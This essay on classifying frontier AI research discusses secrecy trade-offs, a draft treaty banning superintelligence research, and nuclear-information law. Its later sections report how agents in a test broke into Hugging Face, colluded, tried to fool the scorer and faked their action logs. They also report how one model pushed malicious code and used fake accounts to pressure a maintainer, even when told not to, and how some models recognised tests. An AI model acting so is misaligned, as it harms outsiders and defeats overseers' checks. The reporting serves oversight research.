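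Using classification to ban publication would achieve little, because the leading labs have already stopped publishing most of their advances. Aschenbrenner jokes that they share their methods with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. Their methods now get out through hacking, careless talk and people changing jobs. He had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to almost everyone named on a Google paper about its Gemini models. A secrecy law could make it a crime for those researchers to explain Google's methods to a new employer, but American prosecutors would struggle to bring a case against anyone who had moved to China.

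Secrecy also does not stop a rival from making the same discovery. Harris and Harris say that three fairly simple techniques made training DeepSeek's V3 model more than ten times as efficient, and they accept that this was real, independent progress. DeepSeek published the techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked independently when they each discovered the weaknesses in internet encryption that they announced in December 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal this work. But if two companies with similar models could both do it, a Chinese lab whose models reached the same level might not need to steal anything.

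Rivals can also learn from a model that is on sale by sending it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Classifying the weights and training methods would not prevent distillation unless the company also stopped selling the model or became much better at spotting customers who do it.

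### Four months in twenty-four

Even if secrecy delays a rival, it may slow the leader more. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose, for illustration, that 24 months of strict secrecy at American labs left Chinese labs four months behind where they would otherwise have been. The American labs would also work more slowly, because researchers would have to wait for clearances and could not discuss problems freely with colleagues.

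If secrecy slows American research by a fraction *s*, the labs lose 24 × *s* months of progress over the period, and their lead changes by 4 − 24*s* months. The lead grows only if *s* is less than 4/24, or about 17%. A 10% slowdown would set the labs back 2.4 months but still extend their lead by 1.6 months. A 25% slowdown would set them back six months and shrink their lead by two.

The result changes a good deal with the assumed delay:

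| Delay to the rival over 24 months | Slowdown at which secrecy stops paying | Change in lead with a 5% slowdown | With a 10% slowdown | With a 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8% | +0.8 months | −0.4 months | −2.8 months |
| 4 months | 17% | +2.8 months | +1.6 months | −0.8 months |
| 8 months | 33% | +6.8 months | +5.6 months | +3.2 months |

The delay to China depends on how much of its progress comes from theft and how much of that theft secrecy would prevent. If a third of its progress comes from stolen methods and secrecy stops half of the theft, China loses a sixth of its progress, or four months out of 24. Secrecy then breaks even if it slows the labs' own research by a sixth, whatever the length of the period. If only a quarter of China's progress comes from theft and secrecy again stops half, the break-even slowdown falls to 12.5%, and a 10% slowdown leaves a gain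 of just over half a month.

Aschenbrenner reaches a much more favourable answer. He argues that keeping 90% of America's speed as a national advantage is clearly better than having China instantly steal everything and keeping none. That is true if Chinese labs depend entirely on theft and secrecy stops all of it, in which case almost any slowdown would be worth accepting. But DeepSeek's own discoveries show that they do not, and the F-35 case suggests that secrecy would not stop all theft. He also offers the 10% slowdown as an example rather than an estimate.

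The actual slowdown could be larger. Harris and Harris expect strict security to slow research, and they want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less awkward. They also think some researchers would refuse to move to a remote site under surveillance, though they suspect that many of the best would go rather than miss the work. Many researchers at the leading labs are foreign, which would make it harder to give them security clearances. Szilard estimated that need-to-know rules alone delayed the Manhattan Project by a year.

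If the American labs also lost three months of work moving into secure buildings, only one month of the four-month gain would remain, and any continuing slowdown above about 4% would eliminate it. Aschenbrenner argues for starting early because he expects the government to impose strict security eventually and thinks a sudden crackdown would disrupt research more than a gradual one.

Money could be a bigger obstacle than inconvenience. Aschenbrenner wants the computers that run finished models to be as well isolated as those that train them, because a thief could copy the weights from either. Computers with no outside connection cannot serve customers over the internet, so a company would have to keep its best models off the market or accept weaker protection. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest data-centre companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost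 a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and they doubt that the government could pay for the whole project. They propose letting investors profit from any models that the project can sell securely, but nobody yet knows how many would qualify.

Secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile if it is limited to a few methods that Chinese labs would struggle to discover themselves and that only a few people need to know. Classifying everything a frontier lab does would slow far more of its work, and rivals could soon discover much of the protected information anyway.

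### Strong security without a secrecy law

A lab can make its weights much harder to steal without anyone classifying them. In 2024 RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, described five security levels for frontier AI. Ladish explains them by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing emails.
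- SL3 should stop skilled criminal groups. Ladish's example is Lapsus$, which broke into the chip company Nvidia in 2022, mainly by tricking people.
- SL4 should stop most moderately resourced attacks by states, such as those on a lab that is not one of the attacker's priorities.
- SL5 should stop the strongest states even when a lab is one of their main targets.

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The following year, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with SL2. Reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, according to RAND's early work, and Ladish guessed that it might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Strong security therefore slows a lab down whether or not its work is legally classified.

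Most of these protections involve engineering and management. A company can keep weights on isolated machines, limit who may copy them, require two people to approve sensitive actions and pay experts to try to break in. But it lacks a strong enough commercial reason to do all of this, since a competitor that spends less on security can release models sooner. Congress could address that by requiring a certain level of security for the most capable models. Every lab would then bear similar costs, and researchers could still publish their findings.

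Classification would add criminal penalties that do not require proof of theft. Under trade-secret law, prosecutors must show that someone took information the owner was trying to protect. A secrecy law could also punish an employee who carelessly gave away a method, and could stop a lab from publishing its own discovery.

The government can also vet people more thoroughly than an employer, because it has access to police and intelligence records. But Harris and Harris, who favour a government project, think well-chosen private firms could do better and much faster checks than the current clearance system. The main legal difficulty they see is that a lab might be sued for dismissing people over the results. An order or law on background checks could address that without making the research secret.

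Counter-intelligence help is harder to provide without clearances. The FBI may know that a foreign service is targeting a lab but be unable to tell anyone there, because the warning is classified. Clearing a few of the lab's security staff would solve much of this problem and leave the research unclassified. Harris and Harris recommend regular threat briefings for the labs and a quicker way to declassify warnings, even if the government never starts a national project. Arnold supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security guide for AI developers.

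The worked example should therefore compare classification with strong security, not with the labs as they are now. Suppose strong security alone would give three of the four months' delay. Classification would then add only the last month, and would be worthwhile only if it slowed American research by less than a further 4%.

Classification also limits knowledge of a powerful technology to fewer people. Harris and Harris worry about this more than Aschenbrenner does in his chapter. They warn that even if the project succeeded, a small group would control the technology, and the need to prevent leaks would help keep that group small. They want protection for whistleblowers, and officials who can talk to researchers without going through lab executives. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Under their plan, some officials would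 learn more than they do now, but the public would still have to trust those officials.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government needs both to protect the labs' secrets and to monitor what they build. In her testimony for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, she argued that these aims need not conflict. They probably don't when cleared officials do the monitoring. A law could also require labs to tell the public about their models' dangers while keeping the training methods private, roughly as Arnold proposes for intermediate-risk models. This would be harder for models in his top tier, which would themselves be state secrets.

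### Provoking China

A secret American project might lead China to speed up its own. Harris and Harris accept this, and they also expect China to try to sabotage the American project. They think the United States could not hide the project's existence, because a data centre large enough to train a superintelligence would use a conspicuous amount of power. Chinese officials would know that the United States was building something very large, but not what it could do or how close it was to completion, so they might prepare for the worst.

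Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that AI could help the United States locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. A country that thinks it may lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to build more weapons, or to plan to fire them sooner in a crisis. If these fears are exaggerated, making American AI research secret would leave China with less evidence of that.

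Harris and Harris reply that the race is already under way. In January 2025, China announced an investment in AI infrastructure worth about $275 billion, adjusted for local prices. DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Harris and Harris argue that if China sees superintelligence as a weapon, it will feel threatened whether an American company or the American government is building it, and that a company would be easier to steal from and sabotage.

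This is a good answer to the view that leaving AI to private companies would reassure China. But a project could still make matters worse, and the proposed one probably would, because it is meant to go beyond defence and "actively delay" China's progress, using some of the most powerful capabilities of America's security agencies. Its proponents accept that this carries a risk of escalation. A lab that simply guarded its weights well would give China less reason to retaliate.

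Secrecy could also hinder an agreement to slow down. Harris and Harris reject any deal that relies on trusting China, but they want to develop chips that let each country verify what the other is doing with its AI. Such checks would require both governments to reveal something about their most advanced work. A classification system could allow this, and there is a precedent in the arms control treaties under which the United States let Soviet inspectors count its missiles. But officials would have to decide in advance which facts about American AI to let China see.

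## Proposals to restrict research so that nobody builds superintelligence

Aschenbrenner and the founders of Gladstone want American labs to keep developing more powerful AI while hiding the work from China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, want that development to stop. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone, no matter who built it, so they consider methods that bring superintelligence closer as dangerous in the United States as in China.

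### Stopping the work instead of hiding it

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an American national project with what they call a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that could last for decades. They think governments may have to stop people from publishing algorithmic secrets during a Halt, and they suggest studying the born-secret rule, patent secrecy orders and export controls as precedents.

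A national project could use the same secrecy laws as a halt, but its cleared researchers would share methods with each other and hide them from foreigners. Under a halt, nobody would be allowed to develop the methods, including researchers with clearances and the government's own labs. Other countries would also have to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their document is a draft treaty, with a commentary, that the United States and China would lead.

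The draft would protect an employee who told a foreign government about a secret training run, whereas a national project would punish them. It cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese inspectors would have to check the code and approve larger training runs on the spot. Scher and colleagues accept that this would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information. Barnett and Scher ask whether strong security at AI labs could do harm, because it hides the labs' work from other countries.

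### Why the draft limits research as well as chips

Most of the draft deals with computing power. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

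Sixteen of these chips would need about two years to reach the forbidden level, which is impractical for a group working in secret, but better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²², and the same sixteen chips could train it in about a week. Governments would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips and eventually for home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

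Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might need few chips. They therefore conclude that limiting chips would fail without also limiting research, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

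### Article VIII

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed
- ways of training AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of getting around the limits on operations
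- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays free as long as it does not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, part of a new international technical body, would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

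Article VIII gives no examples of either class. The division would set the boundary between them and could propose changes to it. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A researcher could ask for a ruling or a change, but Article VIII provides no appeal to a court or to independent scientists.

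Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting dangerous information in advance, and they compare the division to the officials who decide what counts as a nuclear secret. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of the born-secret rule is unsettled. They think the precedents show that such measures are feasible, but not that they work. Even feasibility is doubtful in this case, because the Atomic Energy Commission failed to issue its rule on private nuclear data.

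Article VIII is also narrower than the comparison suggests, because it restricts only listed subjects and leaves the rest free. That makes it closer to Oscar Ruebhausen's "born free" proposal than to the rule for Restricted Data. But it is stricter in another way, because it would end the prohibited work itself, whereas the nuclear law controls who may know something, and cleared scientists have designed bombs under it for eighty years. Each country would also need a secure system for reporting and containing forbidden discoveries made by accident.

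### Checking that nobody is doing the research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to check that others were obeying such a ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. Five of the methods, such as speeches by national leaders against secret projects, would not normally count as verification but might still reassure other countries. The table shows some of the others.

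| Method | What Scher expects of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Probably the best ways to find secret projects | AI research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| AI that screens a declared lab's code and reports only possible violations | Among the best methods for known labs | Inspectors must be sure that it sees all the code and that nobody has tricked it |
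| Checking training runs on monitored chips for new methods | Especially valuable, because it keeps secret projects out of the largest data centres | Misses training in secret data centres |
| Screening what people ask AI models to do | Among the best methods for known labs | Users can disguise requests, and nearly every relevant chip must be covered |
| Reviewing papers before publication | Eighth in priority of twelve methods for known labs | Some computer scientists work in public long before they write a paper |
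| Signed statements from several employees | Cheap and easy to start | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Lie detectors | At most a reason to investigate further | Scientists have not established that they are reliable |

Pre-publication review, the method closest to classification, ranks well below the top proposals for restricting research. It would mostly catch people already willing to show their work to inspectors.

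The methods aimed at people are more practical than they would be in most industries, because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in their organisations. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 methods for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

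Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They would be even harder to deal with if AI models could do AI research by themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of the model. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code. Governments could try to allow only models too weak to do such research, but nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of a model's abilities.

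Scher also assumes that most people would obey the law, and guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this guess speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years of progress that would let sixteen chips do the job in a week would take about 42 years at 10%, and more than 400 at 1%. This calculation applies only while human effort sets the pace of progress. Scher remains uncertain about how well countries could verify a ban.

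### Research on a few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best evidence that a ban would be hard to enforce. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, listed 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much computing power each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the actual work used more computing power, but researchers short of chips would also use them more carefully.

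Barnett concludes that limits on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal rules. Those rules would have to apply to people whose experiments can run on a single server.

One reply is that an idea which works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older language models they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, and attributed most of the efficiency gains since 2012 to changes whose benefits grow with scale. If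 they are right, limits on chips might slow algorithmic progress considerably, because researchers could neither use the best ideas nor easily recognise them. However, their experiments used small models, and the result depends on how far the trend continues.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers might have found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. Under a halt, anyone still working in secret would look for methods that suit small computers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. They think steering AI towards uses that favour defence may be more feasible than limiting its abilities.

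A research ban could plausibly delay superintelligence by some years, during which a secret project would struggle to test its ideas at scale. The draft calls for the ban to last for decades if necessary, and the longer it lasts, the more its success depends on finding very small projects.

### A paper that halves the cost of training

Suppose a university group that studies deception in AI discovers how to train any language model with half the usual number of operations. The method would let the group train many more small models for its experiments, and it would also benefit small companies. Could the group publish the method?

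The exemption for applications would not cover the paper, because the method works for general-purpose models. The group's safety purpose would not by itself exempt the paper either. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but only to the limits on training runs, and Article VIII has no equivalent for safety research.

The division would therefore have to decide whether halving the cost is a "dramatic" reduction. The draft gives no figure. At the rate its authors assume, a halving equals seven to eight months of normal progress, which does not sound dramatic. But the savings from several such papers would add up, and even this one would let sixteen unmonitored chips train a model in one year instead of two.

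The safety group and a secret project with sixteen chips would both gain from the paper if the saving is as large for small models as for big ones, but both would gain little if it appears only at large scale. The paper therefore cannot help the group's experiments without also helping someone with a few hidden chips. The division could not easily find out at which scales the saving appears, because a large test would itself need approval.

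The division could class the work as controlled. The group could then continue under monitoring and perhaps share the method with approved safety researchers, but small companies would probably lose access to it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that if advances stay inside frontier companies, progress for smaller developers could slow substantially, though they would still catch up eventually if the field kept sharing some of its advances.

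The technical body could instead allow publication and halve its limits on training runs and unmonitored chips. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of eight H100s instead of sixteen, and Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

The wording would be even harder to apply to FlashAttention, a 2022 method that many labs use. It makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. Whether it saves "computational resources" depends on whether officials count operations or hours of chip time, and Article VIII does not specify which.

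### What a ban gives away

A list of forbidden subjects can guide people who want to break the rules. The four categories in Article VIII reveal little, since every lab knows that cheaper training and better chips matter. A ruling on a particular paper would reveal more. If the division prohibited the university group's method, anyone who had heard about the project would learn that the method probably worked, much as Flyorov drew conclusions from the missing physics papers in 1942. For larger training runs, the draft partly avoids this problem by listing permitted techniques instead of prohibited ones.

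The division's own files would be a greater risk. Every member country would send a representative to the division, and governments would have to give it access to all controlled research. A country that planned to cheat would have someone inside the office that collected the most promising ideas. The technical body could limit what each representative saw, but governments would then have to accept rulings they could not fully check.

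### Safety rule or national advantage

Countries outside the Executive Council could also suspect the treaty of protecting the leaders in AI. Companies could keep using models they had already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, while newcomers could not train models that large. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, which could amend the treaty without other countries' consent unless they had admitted more members to the council. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without both powers, and that other members would keep access to chips and existing AI. Mutual inspection would make it difficult for either power to get ahead of the other, but would help other countries less.

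Secrecy rules are more likely to serve a national superintelligence project if they are adopted before a treaty exists. Barnett and Scher want labs to secure their algorithmic secrets now, possibly with government help. If Congress went further and banned the publication of training methods while American labs kept using them, the law would create the same secrecy as a national project, whatever reason Congress gave. For the law to be a step towards a halt, it would also have to stop American labs from developing the methods, and the government would have to let other countries verify that they had stopped.

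It would also have to leave safety findings public. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. They also point out that no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share solutions to safety problems. The draft does less than it could to encourage this openness, because the head of the technical body can publish detailed results from its tests of AI models only after deciding that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

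## Nuclear safety tests of AI models and the place of outside researchers

No treaty or statute yet makes frontier AI research secret in general, but the born-secret rule probably already covers one kind of AI safety test. A tester who checks whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon may get a useful answer. That answer could be Restricted Data, and therefore secret as soon as the model produces it, even if the model assembled it from published physics.

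### When a test creates a secret

Suppose a university researcher without a security clearance asks a chatbot to design part of a nuclear bomb and gets detailed instructions. The researcher's laptop may now hold Restricted Data if the instructions are right, but probably doesn't if they are wrong. The researcher cannot find out whether they are right, because the people who could check them work in the weapons programme and may not discuss them with outsiders. Even saying that a design would never work could help someone trying to build a bomb.

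A researcher does not commit a crime just by asking a model about nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act's penalties depend on the discloser's state of mind. Privately warning the developer is very unlikely to meet that standard. Publishing the transcript as evidence might, and the government could ask a court to block publication. The researcher can therefore say publicly that a model is dangerous, but cannot safely publish the proof.

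Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University think developers face a legal risk too. If a model gives a user instructions for a bomb, that may count as communicating Restricted Data. The energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter those answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter a model whose weights are public, so the weights, or the part of them that contains the nuclear information, might be born secret. If so, everyone who had downloaded the file could hold Restricted Data without knowing it, and no court order could recover all the copies.

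Zhang and Henderson point out that in the *Progressive* case, once Judge Warren had decided that the article was dangerous, he seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to expect harm. A court that followed Warren could treat a developer's own safety warnings as evidence that it had reason to expect harm, even if it never meant to help anyone build a bomb. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in several fields, including nuclear weapons. If such statements create legal risk, companies have a reason to stop making them.

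Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even when a model only combines public facts. That seems too confident, because their main support is Warren's injunction, which is not a binding precedent. They also doubt that restricting information is the best approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson say the government classified the design. Phillips wanted to show that the country needed tighter control of plutonium. If ordinary people can use models as capable as a physics student, controlling nuclear material may again do more good than controlling information.

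The Act could also override state laws. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for mass casualties caused with the help of their models, including through nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already exclusively control nuclear information, since the Act has no clause preserving state powers over it. This argument would not affect a state law's provisions on biological or chemical weapons. Some nuclear provisions may also survive, because in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under Oklahoma law.

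Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and a procedure for getting it tested. The largest labs can talk to officials privately, but smaller developers may not know whom to contact.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic has a private arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff tried to get the models to reveal dangerous nuclear information in a top secret environment, where people with clearances could legally ask realistic questions and judge the answers. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in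 such an environment before.

After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic then built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

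Neither side could share its best test material, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used artificial prompts instead, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

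The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed account for the whole 3.8% error. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80, but it would flag 10,000 out of a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The test was therefore better evidence that the classifier catches dangerous requests than that it avoids flagging harmless ones from students and engineers.

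Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025. The classifier produced false alarms in real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate for real traffic.

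The announcement also leaves out the list of signs and the results of the NNSA's year of testing. It reports how well the filter did on artificial prompts, but not whether Claude ever gave an answer that would have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way, though participation is voluntary. In June 2026 the White House ordered classified cyber tests, which extend closed testing beyond nuclear weapons.

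Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge in secret does little harm to outside research, because academics without clearances could not have judged the answers anyway. The NNSA also has decades of experience in deciding which facts matter. No agency has comparable knowledge of why a model deceives its testers or ignores its instructions. Much of the evidence on those questions comes from people outside both government and the company that built the model.

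### What outside researchers need to see

Outside researchers already have limited access. Most of their assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When developers allow more, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what the researchers study and publish. A classification law that covered all frontier research would affect each kind of access differently:

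| Access | What outsiders can do with it | Likely effect of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Question a released model and record its behaviour | Continues while companies sell the model, but officials could classify some results |
| Deeper access to a model | Remove its safeguards, examine its internal calculations or retrain it | Ends for people without clearances, except on older or foreign models |
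| Internal records | Read logs of what a model did and interview the staff who ran it | Ends for people without clearances |
| Training methods | Investigate why a model came to behave badly | Outsiders rarely have this access now, and the law would stop companies from granting it |

Secrecy rules would affect testing through public use the least, but such testing gives poor evidence about dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that a released model's safeguards can hide what it can do, and that limits on the number of questions can leave testers with too little data. Testers who can turn the safeguards off can measure the model's abilities better. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and train it on their own data. With "white-box" access, they can see and change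 all of its internal states.

Anyone with enough computing power has white-box access to a model whose weights are public. If American law ended the publication of frontier weights, academics could still study older models and those that foreign labs such as DeepSeek publish. They would learn a good deal about language models in general, but could miss behaviour that appears only in the most capable American models.

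Public use also reveals nothing about models that companies keep to themselves. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that outside auditors could not see the risks of these models, and in July 2026 one such model played the main role in an attack on another company.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment, according to the opening statement that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning the agents wrote as they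 worked.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. Within four hours of the first message, they had worked out how the test generated the proofs and could fake one for any task. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them for cheating. The most common goal among the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to a summary of the report by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

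In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of their own actions, making it look as if they had run a different command. The fakes the investigators found were all crude tests, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Both details matter to anyone who monitors agents by reading their logs, and no one could have learned either by questioning a released model. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

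The investigation also corrected the public account of the attack's size. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that only one or two agents had earlier been thought responsible. OpenAI deserves some of the credit because it had disclosed the message board on 5 August and supplied the data.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to studying the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not rerun the prototype under slightly different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the events before and after that week, so the public has only the company's account of them.

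Preparing for outside review can uncover problems too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other people's systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth case in it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

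### The British study of Claude Mythos 5

Unlike METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, could run the model again. In late July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could hack into a practice network. It had given them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

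In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had described the maintainer as a "persona", so AISI wanted to know whether it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before the model submitted the code, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the summary the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue its task, and in others they only asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

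After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. An honest mistake cannot easily explain this. The researchers suggest that the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the job.

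To see whether the problem was more widespread, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
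| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models had low figures, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the responses from its tools were fake.

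Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of the incident from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier output. Newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI's experiments give reason to doubt both that a timely reminder stops most attacks and that later models are safer, though Anthropic's numbers alone suggest both. Readers can compare the two sets of results because both organisations published them.

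The AISI study needed deeper access than a customer gets. The researchers could read all of the models' written reasoning, and they ran the models with cyber safeguards turned off. But they had no information about training, so they could not confirm why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

### Could cleared evaluators do the same work?

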